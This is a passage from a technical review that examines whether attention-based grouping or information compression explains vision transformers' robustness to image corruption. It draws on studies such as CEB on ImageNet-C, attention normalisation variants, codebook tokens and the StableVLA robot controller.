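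A stronger test would change only the grouping. One could shuffle the attention weights in a trained classifier so that each patch averages over the wrong patches, but over the same number of patches and with equally uneven weights. This will reduce accuracy on clean images too, but if grouping causes the robustness, accuracy should fall by a larger proportion on corrupted images.

The most direct test would restore clean groups on a damaged image. Researchers would record a classifier's attention weights on a clean photograph, then use those weights when running the classifier on a snowy copy. This should recover most of the lost accuracy if snow does its harm mainly by spoiling the groups, but little of it if the harm lies in the content of the patches. The experiment would need a control with weights from a different photograph, because any well-behaved weights might help the network recover.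 Li and colleagues came fairly close to this test when they injected the correct object signal into a network's tokens and instance segmentation improved, but their images were clean.

### Pure noise in three networks

Zhou and colleagues base the link between grouping and robustness on an experiment that used Gaussian noise instead of photographs. They fed noise with mean 0 and variance 1 into ViT-S, FAN-S and ResNet-50, and tracked the size of the features from block to block. They call this size the normalised feature norm but give no formula for it.

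In ViT-S, the norm fell rapidly along with the number of significant eigenvalues, the paper's measure of grouping. The trend was clearer in FAN-S. In ResNet-50, the norm fell where the network downsamples (shrinks the feature map) and levelled off across the ordinary convolution blocks, so the total decline was smaller. According to the figure's caption, ResNet-50 does not show the decay at all, which contradicts the text.

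Two quantities that both change steadily with depth will correlate within a network whether or not they are connected. The twelve blocks of ViT-S are not independent observations, and there are only three networks to compare, which differ in many ways.

The choice of input is a larger problem. The experiment uses pure noise, but a classifier has to remove noise while keeping the features of the object in an image. A network that halved every feature at every block would do well in this experiment without changing the ratio of signal to noise.

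The experiment also favors a network that ignores groups over one that averages within them. Pure noise is independent from patch to patch, so it shrinks more when a network averages more patches. Averaging evenly over all 196 patches reduces the standard deviation of the noise to a fourteenth, compared with a fifth for the 25 lawn patches in the earlier example. On a real photograph, the same uniform averaging would mix the dog's features with the lawn's.

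Several ordinary parts of these networks could also produce the curves:

- **Normalisation layers.** A transformer's layer normalisation subtracts each token's mean and divides by its standard deviation before every attention and MLP step. If every token became ten times shorter, the next step would receive practically the same numbers, so a falling norm does not mean that less noise reaches the next block. ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation, which at test time applies fixed scales learned from photographs, so a change in the norm means something different there.
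- **Residual scaling.** FAN multiplies each block's update by a learned number before adding it to the old tokens, which a plain ViT does not do. Suppose a token has length 1 and the update has length 0.5 and points the opposite way. With a multiplier of 1 the new length is 0.5, and with a multiplier of 0.1 it is 0.95. The steeper decay in FAN-S could partly reflect these multipliers.
- **Downsampling.** Averaging four independent noise values into one halves their standard deviation. This is probably why ResNet-50's norm falls at the downsampling steps, and it involves no grouping by content.

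A better measure would compare the damage to a photograph's features with the differences between photographs. If $f_\ell(x)$ stands for the features of image $x$ after block $\ell$, $\eta$ is the corruption and $x'$ is a photograph of another class, the ratio

$$\rho_\ell=\frac{\lVert f_\ell(x+\eta)-f_\ell(x)\rVert}{\lVert f_\ell(x')-f_\ell(x)\rVert}$$

would fall only if the network suppressed the corruption faster than it suppressed the content. Multiplying all the features by a constant would leave it unchanged. Even this ratio would show only that noise declines over the blocks where groups form, and not that the groups remove it.

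### Windows, whole images and no attention

The grouping theory makes a prediction about Swin, the transformer that confines attention to small windows. If robustness comes from gathering related patches across the whole image, then windows should make a network less robust. Zhou and colleagues think that Swin's local attention may hinder global clustering, and they report these figures for small networks:

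| Network | Attention between patches | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | whole image | 79.9% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| Swin-T | windows | 81.3% | 55.4% | 68.1% |
| ConvNeXt-T | none | 82.1% | 59.1% | 72.0% |

DeiT-S retains 4.6 points more than Swin-T, as the theory predicts. But if Swin-T's windows harm robustness by restricting the grouping, a network without attention should do even worse. ConvNeXt-T has no attention, yet it retains almost as much as DeiT-S and labels more corrupted images correctly.

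Even if ConvNeXt groups patches by some other means, the best available measurement suggests that it groups them less well than a transformer does. In the test by Adeli and colleagues, a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet labels scored about ten points lower than a transformer trained on the same labels. In the table, the two kinds of network differ by less than one point in retention. The comparison is loose because Adeli and colleagues tested different networks from those in the table.

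The comparison between DeiT and Swin also doesn't isolate the effect of grouping. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how well Swin groups patches, so the figures test whether windows reduce robustness but leave open whether they reduce grouping. Swin's windows also stop being local in its last stage, where a 224 by 224 pixel image becomes a 7 by 7 map that fits in one window. The restriction is therefore weakest in the later blocks, where Zhou and colleagues found that clusters mainly form. Swin also starts from patches of 4 by 4 pixels, compared with 16 by 16 for DeiT, so its first layer has fewer pixels over which to average out noise. Any of these differences might explain the 4.6-point gap.

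At the largest size, the same paper's results seem to favour attention over the whole image more strongly, with retention rates of 76.7% for DeiT-B, 73.6% for ConvNeXt-B and 72.3% for Swin-B. The figures for the last two are doubtful. Both models have the same corrupted accuracy as the next size down (61.7% for ConvNeXt and 60.4% for Swin), although ConvNeXt-B's mCE is 4.4 points lower than ConvNeXt-S's. The breakdown by corruption gives ConvNeXt-B an average of 63.6%, which would make its retention rate 75.9%, less than a point behind DeiT-B's.

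Global attention does better in segmentation, where a network has to label every pixel. On corrupted street scenes, a network built on DeiT-S retained 72.9% of its clean score, compared with 68.6% for ConvNeXt-T and about 61% for Swin-T. Part of DeiT's advantage in retention comes from its lower clean score, since on corrupted scenes it led ConvNeXt by only 55.4 to 54.2. Swin scored seven points below ConvNeXt on corrupted scenes, although their clean scores were within a point of each other.

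### Does good segmentation go with robustness?

A few studies measure both how well networks separate objects and how well they resist corruption, but not in a way that shows whether the first causes the second. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) found that a segmentation network's score on clean images strongly indicates its robustness, and that transformers were more robust than other architectures. This could mean that networks which separate objects better also resist corruption better. It could equally mean that generally stronger networks do better on both measures. The networks were also trained to segment, so the result does not show whether grouping helps a classifier.

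Results for another form of attention suggest that general quality accounts for much of it. *QUEST* (2026) replaces standard attention with a variant that improves segmentation, and tests it under the same 16 corruption types that Zhou and colleagues used. These are the scores on ADE20K, measured by overlap with the true regions:

| Network | Attention | Clean | Corrupted | Corrupted / clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
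| ViT-Ti | standard | 37.34 | 32.19 | 86.2% |
| ViT-Ti | QUEST | 38.87 | 33.55 | 86.3% |
| ViT-S | standard | 43.43 | 38.45 | 88.5% |
| ViT-S | QUEST | 44.13 | 39.19 | 88.8% |

The variant segments both clean and corrupted images better than the original model, but corruption lowers its score by almost the same proportion. Better segmentation did not make the network noticeably more resistant to corruption.

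For classifiers, *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) measures both the mean corruption error (mCE) and the overlap between attention maps and object masks. It reports that transformers trained only on class labels come close to DINO in this overlap, whereas Caron and colleagues found a wide gap. The two studies used different thresholds for turning attention into a mask (0.9 and 0.6, respectively). If the threshold affects how networks rank by grouping, it would also affect any correlation between grouping and robustness.

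Good localisation doesn't guarantee robustness in individual images either. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* applies Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions that most support the predicted class, to example images from ImageNet-C. The maps from BiT, a large convolutional network, sometimes look more appealing than the transformer's, yet slight corruption was enough to change BiT's predictions. The paper attributes the transformer's stability to its use of context from the whole image. A few images can't settle the question, but they count against the idea that locating the object makes a network robust.

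*Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) fine-tunes transformers so that their relevance maps, which estimate how much each patch contributed to a prediction, cover more of the foreground and less of the background. After fine-tuning, the maps matched object masks better, and the models corrected some wrong predictions on robustness data sets. But the paper's examples concern classifiers that had relied on a misleading background, and one of its main tests changes the position, rotation and size of objects. These failures differ from losing accuracy to blur or sensor noise. Changing which patches a classifier relies on is also different from changing which patches it groups together.

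### Other ways to normalise attention

If the distribution of attention weights creates the groups, then changing that distribution should affect robustness. In *Your Attention Matters*, Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared five versions of attention in vision transformers on small image datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain 32-by-32-pixel images in 10 and 100 classes, and Imagenette contains larger photographs in ten.

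The versions differ in how they turn query–key scores into weights:

- Softmax is the standard version.
- Sigmoid gives each pair of tokens its own weight between 0 and 1, so tokens do not compete.
- Linear attention replaces the exponential with a cheaper function.
- Cosine attention uses the angle between query and key and ignores their lengths.
- Doubly stochastic attention rescales the rows and columns of the weight table in turn until both add up to one.

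Ordinary self-attention fixes the sum of each query's weights over the input tokens, while Slot Attention fixes the sum of each input token's weights over the slots. Doubly stochastic attention fixes both sums, so no token can receive large weights from every query. This prevents a single damaged patch from dominating the whole image, but it also prevents the network from ignoring that patch.

Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues first tried Gaussian noise and saw little difference between the versions, so they switched to artificial fog. The table gives accuracy when they trained on clean images and tested on foggy ones, with the share of clean accuracy retained in brackets:

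| Attention | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 67.0% (76%) | 33.5% (52%) | 63% (82%) |
| Doubly stochastic | 67.2% (76%) | 29% (49%) | 63.5% (84%) |
| Cosine | 64.0% (72%) | 32% (52%) | 56% (74%) |
| Linear | 68.0% (76%) | 21.5% (39%) | 58% (76%) |
| Sigmoid | 61.5% (70%) | 24% (42%) | 49% (72%) |

Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues conclude that doubly stochastic attention is the most robust. Their strongest evidence comes from networks with fog in both the training and test images. In those networks, doubly stochastic attention retained 95.5%, 81.9% and 99.9% of clean accuracy on the three data sets, against 92.0%, 80.0% and 94.8% for softmax. But these networks had already trained on fog, so the result doesn't show robustness to an unfamiliar corruption. When only the test images had fog, doubly stochastic attention beat softmax by less than a point of accuracy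 on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, and was 4.5 points behind on CIFAR-100. Softmax had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-100 in every condition, including clean images, where it scored 65% against 59.2% for doubly stochastic attention.

Sigmoid attention removes the competition between tokens, which Zhou and colleagues regard as a way of selecting tokens. It retained less than softmax on all three data sets. That fits the view that competition helps, although sigmoid networks were also worse on clean images, by more than seven points on CIFAR-100 and nine on Imagenette.

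Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues tuned the number of heads, the width and the learning rate separately for each version, so the networks differ in more than their normalisation. They report a single corruption and no measure of how well any network grouped its patches. Linear attention trained on fog scored 1.0% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, so at least one training run failed. The safest conclusion is that, among these versions, normalisation matters less for Gaussian noise than for fog, and that no version was best throughout.

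### Limiting what attention passes between patches

A cleaner way to ask what attention contributes is to control how much it transmits. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, did this by placing an information bottleneck after each of the 36 attention heads of a small vision transformer. A small encoder turns the head's output $\Delta$ into a random code $z$, and a decoder turns the code back into an update for the token. The training loss adds a charge for the information in the code:

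$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}}+\beta\sum_{\ell,i}\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\Delta_i^{\ell})\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}}$ is the classification loss, $i$ runs over patches and $\ell$ over layers. If a head sends every patch the same message, its code follows the standard Gaussian and its penalty is zero. A large $\beta$ therefore makes most heads send every patch the same message, and $\beta=0$ removes the penalty. This objective is an information bottleneck by construction, unlike the derivation of Zhou and colleagues, and its target is the class label.

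Murphy trained these networks on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 categories. A network with its attention blocks removed, which classifies each patch separately and averages the results, reached 69.2% accuracy, while the unmodified transformer reached 78.2%. About one nat of information (1.44 bits) for every ten patches raised accuracy by one or two points, and one nat per patch added about two more. All forms of attention together, including grouping, therefore add about nine points to this network's accuracy on clean images.

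At $\beta=10$ only one head remained active, and it seemed to respond to repetition. Murphy tested this by copying a randomly chosen patch to 4, 16 or 64 other places in its image. The head's message shifted further as the number of copies increased. Networks trained from three different random starting points all developed such a head. So when communication is tightly limited, the most useful information a patch can receive from the others seems to be whether similar patches exist elsewhere. Detecting similar patches is closer to grouping by similarity, or to detecting texture, than to finding objects.

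Murphy also measured how closely the class predictions from an image's patches agreed. Without attention, the predictions were often spread over the equivalent of more than 50 classes, and agreement rose smoothly as attention could transmit more information. This agreement may be another source of robustness. If most patches predict "dog", the average prediction can still be "dog" when snow covers a few of them, whether or not the network has separated the dog from the lawn.

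Murphy studied how these networks classify clean images. Testing the same networks on ImageNet-C would show whether those whose attention can transmit more information keep a larger share of their accuracy. This would test communication between patches, not grouping alone, but it would separate the effect of attention from the effects of the training recipe and most of the architecture.

### Clustering tokens by hand

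Rossigneux, Kucher and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs*, group tokens explicitly instead of relying on attention to do it. They work with LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images by passing visual tokens to a language model. To save computation, their method reduces an image's 576 tokens to as few as 16, and it requires no retraining.

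It begins with k-means clustering, in which tokens that receive more attention count for more. A modified distance limits the pull of outliers, because noise pushes some tokens far from where they belong. The method keeps one token per cluster and then moves it towards the cluster's centre. If $\mathbf{v}$ is the token, $\mathbf{c}$ the centre, and $\delta$ the median distance of the cluster's tokens from the centre, the new token is

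$$\tilde{\mathbf{v}}=\alpha\mathbf{v}+(1-\alpha)\mathbf{c},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\delta^2}{\lVert\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{c}\rVert^2+\delta^2}.$$

A token at the median distance moves halfway to the centre, and one at twice that distance moves 80% of the way. This is a hand-built version of what attention does according to the grouping theory, which is to pull each token towards the average of its group and treat the difference partly as noise.

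Rossigneux and colleagues compared their method with three other ways of discarding tokens, using a benchmark of open-ended questions on which a language model grades the answers from 0 to 1. With 16 tokens, their method scored 0.271 on clean images, and the others scored between 0.211 and 0.239. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, it scored 0.147, and the others scored 0.132 or 0.133. Although their method scored highest in both conditions, it retained 54% of its clean score, while the others retained 56% to 63%. By this measure, the explicit grouping did not make the model more robust to this noise.

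The move towards the cluster centre tests the theory most directly, and the results for it conflict. With 16 tokens and fairly heavy noise, adding this step raises the score from 0.193 to 0.222 in one table of Rossigneux and colleagues, but lowers it from 0.174 to 0.160 in another. The complete method's score under the heaviest noise also varies, from 0.140 in the text to 0.147 in one table and 0.193 in another. This spread is wider than the gains the step is supposed to bring. With 50 or 144 tokens, the step sometimes raised the score and sometimes lowered it. Rossigneux and colleagues conclude that the denoising can do harm under severe Gaussian noise.

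A visualization of one image's tokens suggests why. The tokens form several separate clusters when the image is clean, but the clusters begin to merge under heavy noise. A cluster's centre is a good guide to what a token should be only if the cluster survives the corruption. This supports the idea that corruption damages groups, but it also means that a network cannot rely on grouping to repair the features it needs to form those groups.

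### Attention under damage

Corruption also changes where attention goes. *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* (2023) reports that vision transformers concentrate their attention on very few tokens and suggests that this makes the attention fragile under corruption. Its remedy is a learned average pooling that lets each token gather information from others before the attention step. The attention maps then change less when the image is corrupted. If the groups follow from the attention weights, they should also shift when a corruption moves the weights. Because the remedy works by averaging, it fits the modest view that attention smooths noise at least as well as it fits an explanation based on objects.

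A stable answer also does not require stable attention, at least under mild noise. Rossigneux and colleagues ranked LLaVA's visual tokens by the attention they received and then added mild Gaussian noise. Only 13% of the top 15 tokens stayed in the top 15, but accuracy hardly changed, apparently because neighbouring patches carry nearly the same information and can replace one another.

When only some patches are damaged, a transformer can ignore them. This selection is simpler than grouping because the network does not need to know which of the other patches belong together. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) corrupted individual patches and found that transformers coped better than ResNets, even in a comparison designed to be fair to both. It attributes this to self-attention's ability to ignore the damaged patches. When an attacker designed the patch, however,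 the transformer was more vulnerable than the ResNet because the patch could draw attention to itself. Both results match the earlier example of three tokens, in which self-attention could either discard the damaged token or let it dominate.

The clearest causal evidence about attention between patches comes from *From Drop-off to Recovery* (Wu, Kim and Akata, 2026). Wu and colleagues built three multimodal language models from the same language model and different vision encoders, and trained a small linear classifier at each layer to predict what each patch shows. The predictions became worse when the image tokens entered the language model and then improved over its layers. To test whether attention between image tokens caused the improvement, they cut connections between these tokens inside the models.

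They chose images in which the model confused two classes, for example by labelling patches of ceiling as sky. They then blocked one class at a time by setting the attention scores for its tokens to minus infinity before the softmax at every layer, so that no image token could attend to them. When they blocked the tokens wrongly labelled "sky", the remaining errors disappeared in earlier layers than usual. When they blocked the tokens correctly labelled "ceiling", the errors lasted longer, and the later layers ended up worse than in the unmodified model. So the correctly labelled patches were helping to correct their mislabelled neighbours, which is a form of grouping.

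In another experiment, Wu and colleagues found that a patch needs only a modest number of neighbours for this. Language models normally let each token attend only to earlier tokens, so the top-left patch of an image, which comes first, can't use information from any other patch. Letting image tokens attend in both directions raised accuracy at that patch by about 14 points, but the gain shrank quickly for later patches. With two of the three encoders, the best overall segmentation score rose by less than half a point.

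These experiments used clean images and tested segmentation, and the evidence from blocking consists of maps for selected images. Blocking "ceiling" may also remove many more tokens than blocking "sky", so a control that blocked equal numbers of tokens at random would show how much of the effect depends on their labels. Still, grouping could plausibly lead to robustness through this mechanism, because the model could recover the label of a ceiling patch hidden by frost from the clear patches around it.

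The same mechanism can also spread errors, since the patches mislabelled as sky were making their neighbours harder to label correctly. The mechanism should therefore help most when a corruption spares many patches, as snow and frost often do, and least when it affects every patch. The figures of Zhou and colleagues do not show that pattern. Their small transformer's lead over the retrained ResNet-50 was about as large on noise, which affects the whole image, as on snow and frost.

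## Does discarding information make image classifiers more robust?

The information bottleneck explanation is easier to test than the grouping explanation, because any network can be trained to discard information. It is hard to change a transformer's grouping without changing everything else its attention does. If irrelevant detail makes classifiers fragile, a network that learns to drop it should lose less accuracy on corrupted images. A large study of convolutional networks found this effect. Later experiments with transformers and robots are harder to interpret, partly because it is difficult to determine how much information an ordinary network discards.

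### A loss that charges for information

The information bottleneck objective contains mutual information, which nobody can compute exactly for photographs, because that would require the probability of every possible image. The variational information bottleneck (VIB), which Alemi and colleagues published in 2017, replaces each term with a bound that can be estimated from samples. The network turns an image $x$ into a random code $z$, a classifier $q(y\mid z)$ predicts the label from the code, and a simple distribution $q(z)$ stands in for the true distribution of codes. The loss to minimise is

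$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log q(y\mid z)+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(z\mid x)}{q(z)}\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, applied to a noisy code. On average, the second term is at least as large as the information the code carries about the image. Murphy's penalty on attention heads has the same form.

Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, proposed a version that charges only for the irrelevant part. He suspected that several failures of neural networks, including overconfidence and vulnerability to attackers, have a common cause in keeping too much information about the training data. The information in a code splits into two parts:

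$$I(X;Z)=I(Y;Z)+I(X;Z\mid Y).$$

The last term is the residual information, which is what the code reveals about the image to someone who already knows the label. In the earlier example of two dog and two boat photographs, the code that records the photograph's number has one residual bit, and the code that records only the label has none. VIB charges for every bit the code carries. The conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) charges only for the residual ones, by comparing each code with a learned distribution for its class:

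$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log q(y\mid z)+e^{-\rho}\log\frac{p(z\mid x)}{q(z\mid y)}\Big].$$

The parameter $\rho$ sets the strength of compression, and lower values compress more. It equals $\log(\beta-1)$, so $\rho=0$ corresponds to $\beta=2$ in the original objective, and a very large $\rho$ turns the bottleneck off. When every image has a single label, Fischer expects a sufficiently powerful network at $\rho=0$ to keep only the information about the label.

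The two objectives are equivalent when mutual information is exact, and they differ in how well they approximate it. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* describes CEB's bound as the tighter one, but *The Supervised Information Bottleneck* reports that Geiger and Fischer later showed this is true only under certain conditions.

In practice, CEB needs only a small change to an existing classifier. Researchers remove the last layer of a ResNet-50, which leaves 2,048 numbers $f(x)$ for each image, and during training they add independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 to each number. A linear classifier then reads the noisy code. The network also learns a mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}_y$ for each class, and the charge works out, on average, to

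$$\frac{e^{-\rho}}{2}\,\lVert f(x)-\boldsymbol{\mu}_y\rVert^2 .$$

An image whose features lie 2 units from its class mean adds 2 to the loss at $\rho=0$, 0.10 at $\rho=3$ and 0.005 at $\rho=6$. This penalty pulls the features of all images in a class towards one point. It therefore groups whole images by label, whereas visual grouping groups patches by object.

The noise is essential because without it, the network could shrink all its features and class means by a factor of 100, which would cut the penalty by a factor of 10,000, and the classifier could multiply its weights by 100 to make the same predictions. With noise of fixed size, shrinking the features would make the differences between classes small relative to the noise. The noise is switched off at test time, so the trained network runs exactly like an ordinary ResNet.

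### Eighty-six networks on ImageNet-C

In 2020, Fischer and Alemi trained 86 networks on ImageNet to test CEB. They used ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-152, and trained each without augmentation, with AutoAugment (a published recipe of image distortions), and with AutoAugment and every layer twice as wide. For each of these six setups, they trained one network with the ordinary loss and ten with CEB, at $\rho=1,2,\dots,10$. For the two wide setups, they trained ten more in which the class means also served as the classifier.

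The table compares each ordinary network with the CEB network that had the best clean accuracy. The arrows run from the ordinary loss to CEB.

| Network | $\rho$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | Retention rate (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no augmentation | 4 | 76.0 → 77.2 | 39.1 → 43.1 | 51 → 56 | 77.0 → 72.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 6 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 49.2 → 51.0 | 63 → 65 | 64.4 → 62.1 |
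| ResNet-50, double width | 3 | 78.2 → 79.8 | 51.1 → 54.5 | 65 → 68 | 62.0 → 57.8 |
| ResNet-152, no augmentation | 3 | 77.6 → 78.4 | 43.2 → 48.1 | 56 → 61 | 71.9 → 65.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 3 | 79.3 → 80.1 | 54.8 → 56.7 | 69 → 71 | 57.4 → 55.0 |
| ResNet-152, double width | 2 | 79.3 → 80.7 | 54.5 → 58.2 | 69 → 72 | 57.8 → 53.2 |

CEB lowered the mCE of all six networks by 2.3 to 6.2 points. The retention rate also rose, so better clean accuracy does not fully explain the gain. Across the six networks and fifteen corruptions, CEB had the lower error in 89 of 90 comparisons. The exception was contrast in the augmented ResNet-152, where its error was 0.1 points higher. Classifying with the class means lowered the widest network's mCE slightly further, to 52.6.

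CEB's gains were largest on noise, as the idea of discarding irrelevant detail would predict. In the ResNet-50 without augmentation, it cut the error by an average of 7.7 points on the three noise corruptions, 4.4 on weather, 2.6 on digital corruptions and 2.3 on blur. The FAN block, however, had helped its transformer most on blur. The two experiments started from very different networks, but their results give no reason to think that FAN and CEB work in the same way.

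Augmentation improved robustness much more than compression did. AutoAugment alone lowered the ResNet-50's mCE by 12.6 points, from 77.0 to 64.4, while CEB alone lowered it by 5.0. Adding CEB to AutoAugment lowered it by only another 2.3 points, which suggests that the two methods remove some of the same weaknesses.

The comparison favours CEB a little, because each CEB network in the table is the best of ten, while each ordinary network is a single run. The best was chosen using the clean test images, and ImageNet-C consists of corrupted copies of those images. In a stricter comparison, Fischer and Alemi chose the CEB network whose clean accuracy was closest to the ordinary network's. These CEB networks still had higher average accuracy than the ordinary ones at all five severities. They were also better calibrated, meaning that their confidence scores were closer to how often they were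 right.

It is unclear whether the benefit comes from compression or from regularisation in general. CEB adds noise and pulls features towards class means, and either might reduce overfitting for reasons that have little to do with information. Results for the wide ResNet-152 are consistent with the regularisation explanation. With the ordinary loss, it had the same clean accuracy as the narrower version but a slightly worse mCE, which Fischer and Alemi took as a sign of overfitting. CEB improved the wide network more than the narrow one.

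### How much compression is too much?

Before the ImageNet study, Fischer and Alemi trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10, with $\rho$ from −1 to 5 in steps of 0.25. Lower $\rho$ means more compression. Resistance to adversarial attacks rose as $\rho$ fell, while clean accuracy stayed between 93.9% and 95.1%. This trend is better evidence that compression improves robustness than a single comparison would be.

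Fischer and Alemi tested only two networks on the corrupted version of CIFAR-10. The mCE was 61.2 at $\rho=5$ and 52.0 at $\rho=0$ (relative to a different baseline from ImageNet's). They warn that AutoAugment's default settings for CIFAR-10 include changes of brightness and contrast, which amounts to training on two of the test corruptions. Their figures are therefore not comparable with those of other studies. The two networks can still be usefully compared with each other because both had the same augmentation, but there is no figure for a network without a bottleneck.

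Fischer and Alemi report that only the networks with $\rho\ge 1$ trained successfully and that the rest collapsed to guessing, yet the more robust of the two networks had $\rho=0$. They do not explain the discrepancy.

The collapse shows that the penalty on information can be too strong. At low $\rho$, when a network can't yet predict the label well, the penalty on its features outweighs the improvement in prediction, so the network minimizes its loss by ignoring the image. To avoid this, the researchers started training with almost no penalty and raised it gradually. According to the preprint of *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, a ResNet-50 still failed to learn ImageNet at $\rho=0$. A ResNet-152 learned after other changes to its training, but reached only about 72% accuracy. The best values of $\rho$ in the table are between 2 and 6, well above the value at which a network should in theory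 keep only information about the label.

### Compression without labels

*Compressive Visual Representations* (Lee, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) applies CEB to self-supervised networks, which learn without labels from pairs of altered copies (views) of the same photograph. One view is the input and the other is the target, so the residual information is whatever the code retains about one view that the other does not share. The researcher's choice of crops and colour changes therefore determines which information counts as irrelevant.

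Lee and colleagues report that compression improved both accuracy and robustness to a wide range of changes in the test images. A ResNet-50 trained with the compressed version of BYOL, a relative of DINO, reached 76.0% on ImageNet with a linear classifier, compared with 76.5% for a network trained on labels.

They also offer another explanation for the robustness, based on smoothness. A function is smooth in their sense if a small change in the input can produce only a small change in the output, and the Lipschitz constant $L$ is the largest ratio between the two. For their network's random code,

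$$L^2\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2}\,\max\big(\mathrm{KL}[\,p(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x+\Delta x)\,],\;\mathrm{KL}[\,p(z\mid x+\Delta x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\,]\big).$$

If $x+\Delta x$ is the second view, the CEB penalty pushes these divergences down. For a Gaussian code like Fischer and Alemi's, each divergence is half the squared distance between the two sets of features, so the penalty directly limits how far the features move between views.

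Lee and colleagues note that the compression penalty lowers only a lower bound on $L$, and only for the pairs seen in training, so a compressed network could still be very unsmooth elsewhere. The argument also fits their compressed SimCLR, which encodes both views with the same network, better than their compressed BYOL, which does not. Still, the smoothness explanation does not depend on any claim about bits of information. A network whose features barely change when someone crops or recolours a photograph may well be steadier under other changes too.

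### Rounding patches to a codebook

Quantisation is a cruder way to discard information, and can be applied to a transformer's input. Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, trained an encoder that assigns each patch to the nearest entry in a learned codebook of 1,024 vectors. The transformer receives that vector instead of, or alongside, the usual token computed from the pixels.

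A choice among 1,024 entries carries at most 10 bits, so 196 patches carry at most 1,960 bits, whereas the raw pixels of a single patch take up 6,144 bits.

Rounding can remove a small disturbance completely or enlarge it. Suppose an encoder's output is rounded to the nearest of 0, 1 and 2. Adding noise of 0.2 to an output of 0.9 gives 1.1, and both values round to 1, so the noise disappears. But adding the same noise to an output of 1.4 gives 1.6, which rounds to 2 instead of 1, so an error of 0.2 becomes an error of 1.

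Mao and colleagues trained transformers with pixel tokens, with codes only, and with both. They also tried MLP-Mixer, a network that uses MLPs instead of self-attention to mix patches. These are the mCE scores:

| Network | Pixel tokens | Codes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 62.0 | 66.8 | 56.9 |
| ViT-B | 53.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 |
| ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 49.6 | 45.9 | 38.7 |
| MLP-Mixer | 81.1 | 80.8 | 72.1 |

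The networks that received both pixels and codes did best throughout, although they had access to pixel detail that the codes leave out. If discarding information caused the robustness, the networks that received only the codes should have done best, but in the two transformers trained on standard ImageNet alone, they did worse than the ordinary version. The smallest codebook, which compresses the most, also had the highest error of the three sizes, with an mCE of 58.6 at 1,024 entries, 57.3 at 4,096 and 57.9 at 8,192.

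Codes alone were much more useful for images in which the texture changes but the shape remains. ViT-B's accuracy rose from 28.6% to 39.1% on sketches, and from 38.2% to 48.8% on paintings, cartoons and other renditions. Blur and noise are different because they also affect the encoder that chooses the codes. Perhaps a transformer with both inputs can use each to check the other.

The discreteness of the codes seems to matter. When Mao and colleagues replaced the codes with continuous features from a convolutional network, the gain disappeared, so it didn't come simply from giving the transformer more features. But the benefit doesn't depend on self-attention, since MLP-Mixer, which has none, gained nine points from the codes, compared with about seven for ViT-B.

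### Channel attention in a robot controller

StableVLA, released by Fu and colleagues in May 2026, again applies the bottleneck argument to channel attention. It is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. A vision encoder turns the images into tokens, a projector converts these into a form a language model can use, and the language model's features determine the actions. Fu and colleagues found that corrupting the images changed the features sharply at the projector, which in most such models is a small MLP. They replaced the projector in a baseline model, VLA-Adapter, and kept the rest of its design.

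The replacement adds their channel attention to an MLP:

$$\mathbf{Z}=\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{X})+\tanh(\lambda)\,\mathrm{IB}(\mathbf{X}).$$

$\mathrm{IB}$ is the covariance attention with sigmoid gates whose derivation is discussed above. It adds fewer than 10 million parameters. The MLP path keeps the fine spatial detail that precise movements need and that the attention path tends to lose. In training, Fu and colleagues sometimes switch off the MLP path to make the model rely on the attention path.

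The tests apply ImageNet-C's corruption algorithms to the robot's camera images in simulation. The LIBERO benchmark has four sets of tasks, scored by success rate. CALVIN's score is the average number of tasks completed in a row, out of five. Neither model was trained on these corruptions.

| Benchmark | VLA-Adapter, clean | StableVLA, clean | VLA-Adapter, severity 5 | StableVLA, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
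| LIBERO-Spatial | 96.0% | 96.2% | 58.5% | 82.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 96.8% | 98.8% | 29.3% | 70.2% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4% | 98.0% | 47.3% | 71.9% |
| LIBERO-Long | 94.4% | 93.6% | 26.2% | 45.3% |
| CALVIN | 4.14 | 4.17 | 1.44 | 1.51 |

The LIBERO gains are large, with almost no loss on clean images. On CALVIN, the gain at severity 5 is 0.07 of a task. This could easily be chance, because five checkpoints of the baseline, saved at different stages of training, ranged from 3.60 to 4.14 tasks on clean images. The gain is also an average across corruptions. At severity 5, StableVLA did better than the baseline under Gaussian noise, strong blur and JPEG compression, but worse under fog, frost, snow and altered brightness. Under snow, it completed 1.62 tasks, compared with 2.73 for the baseline.

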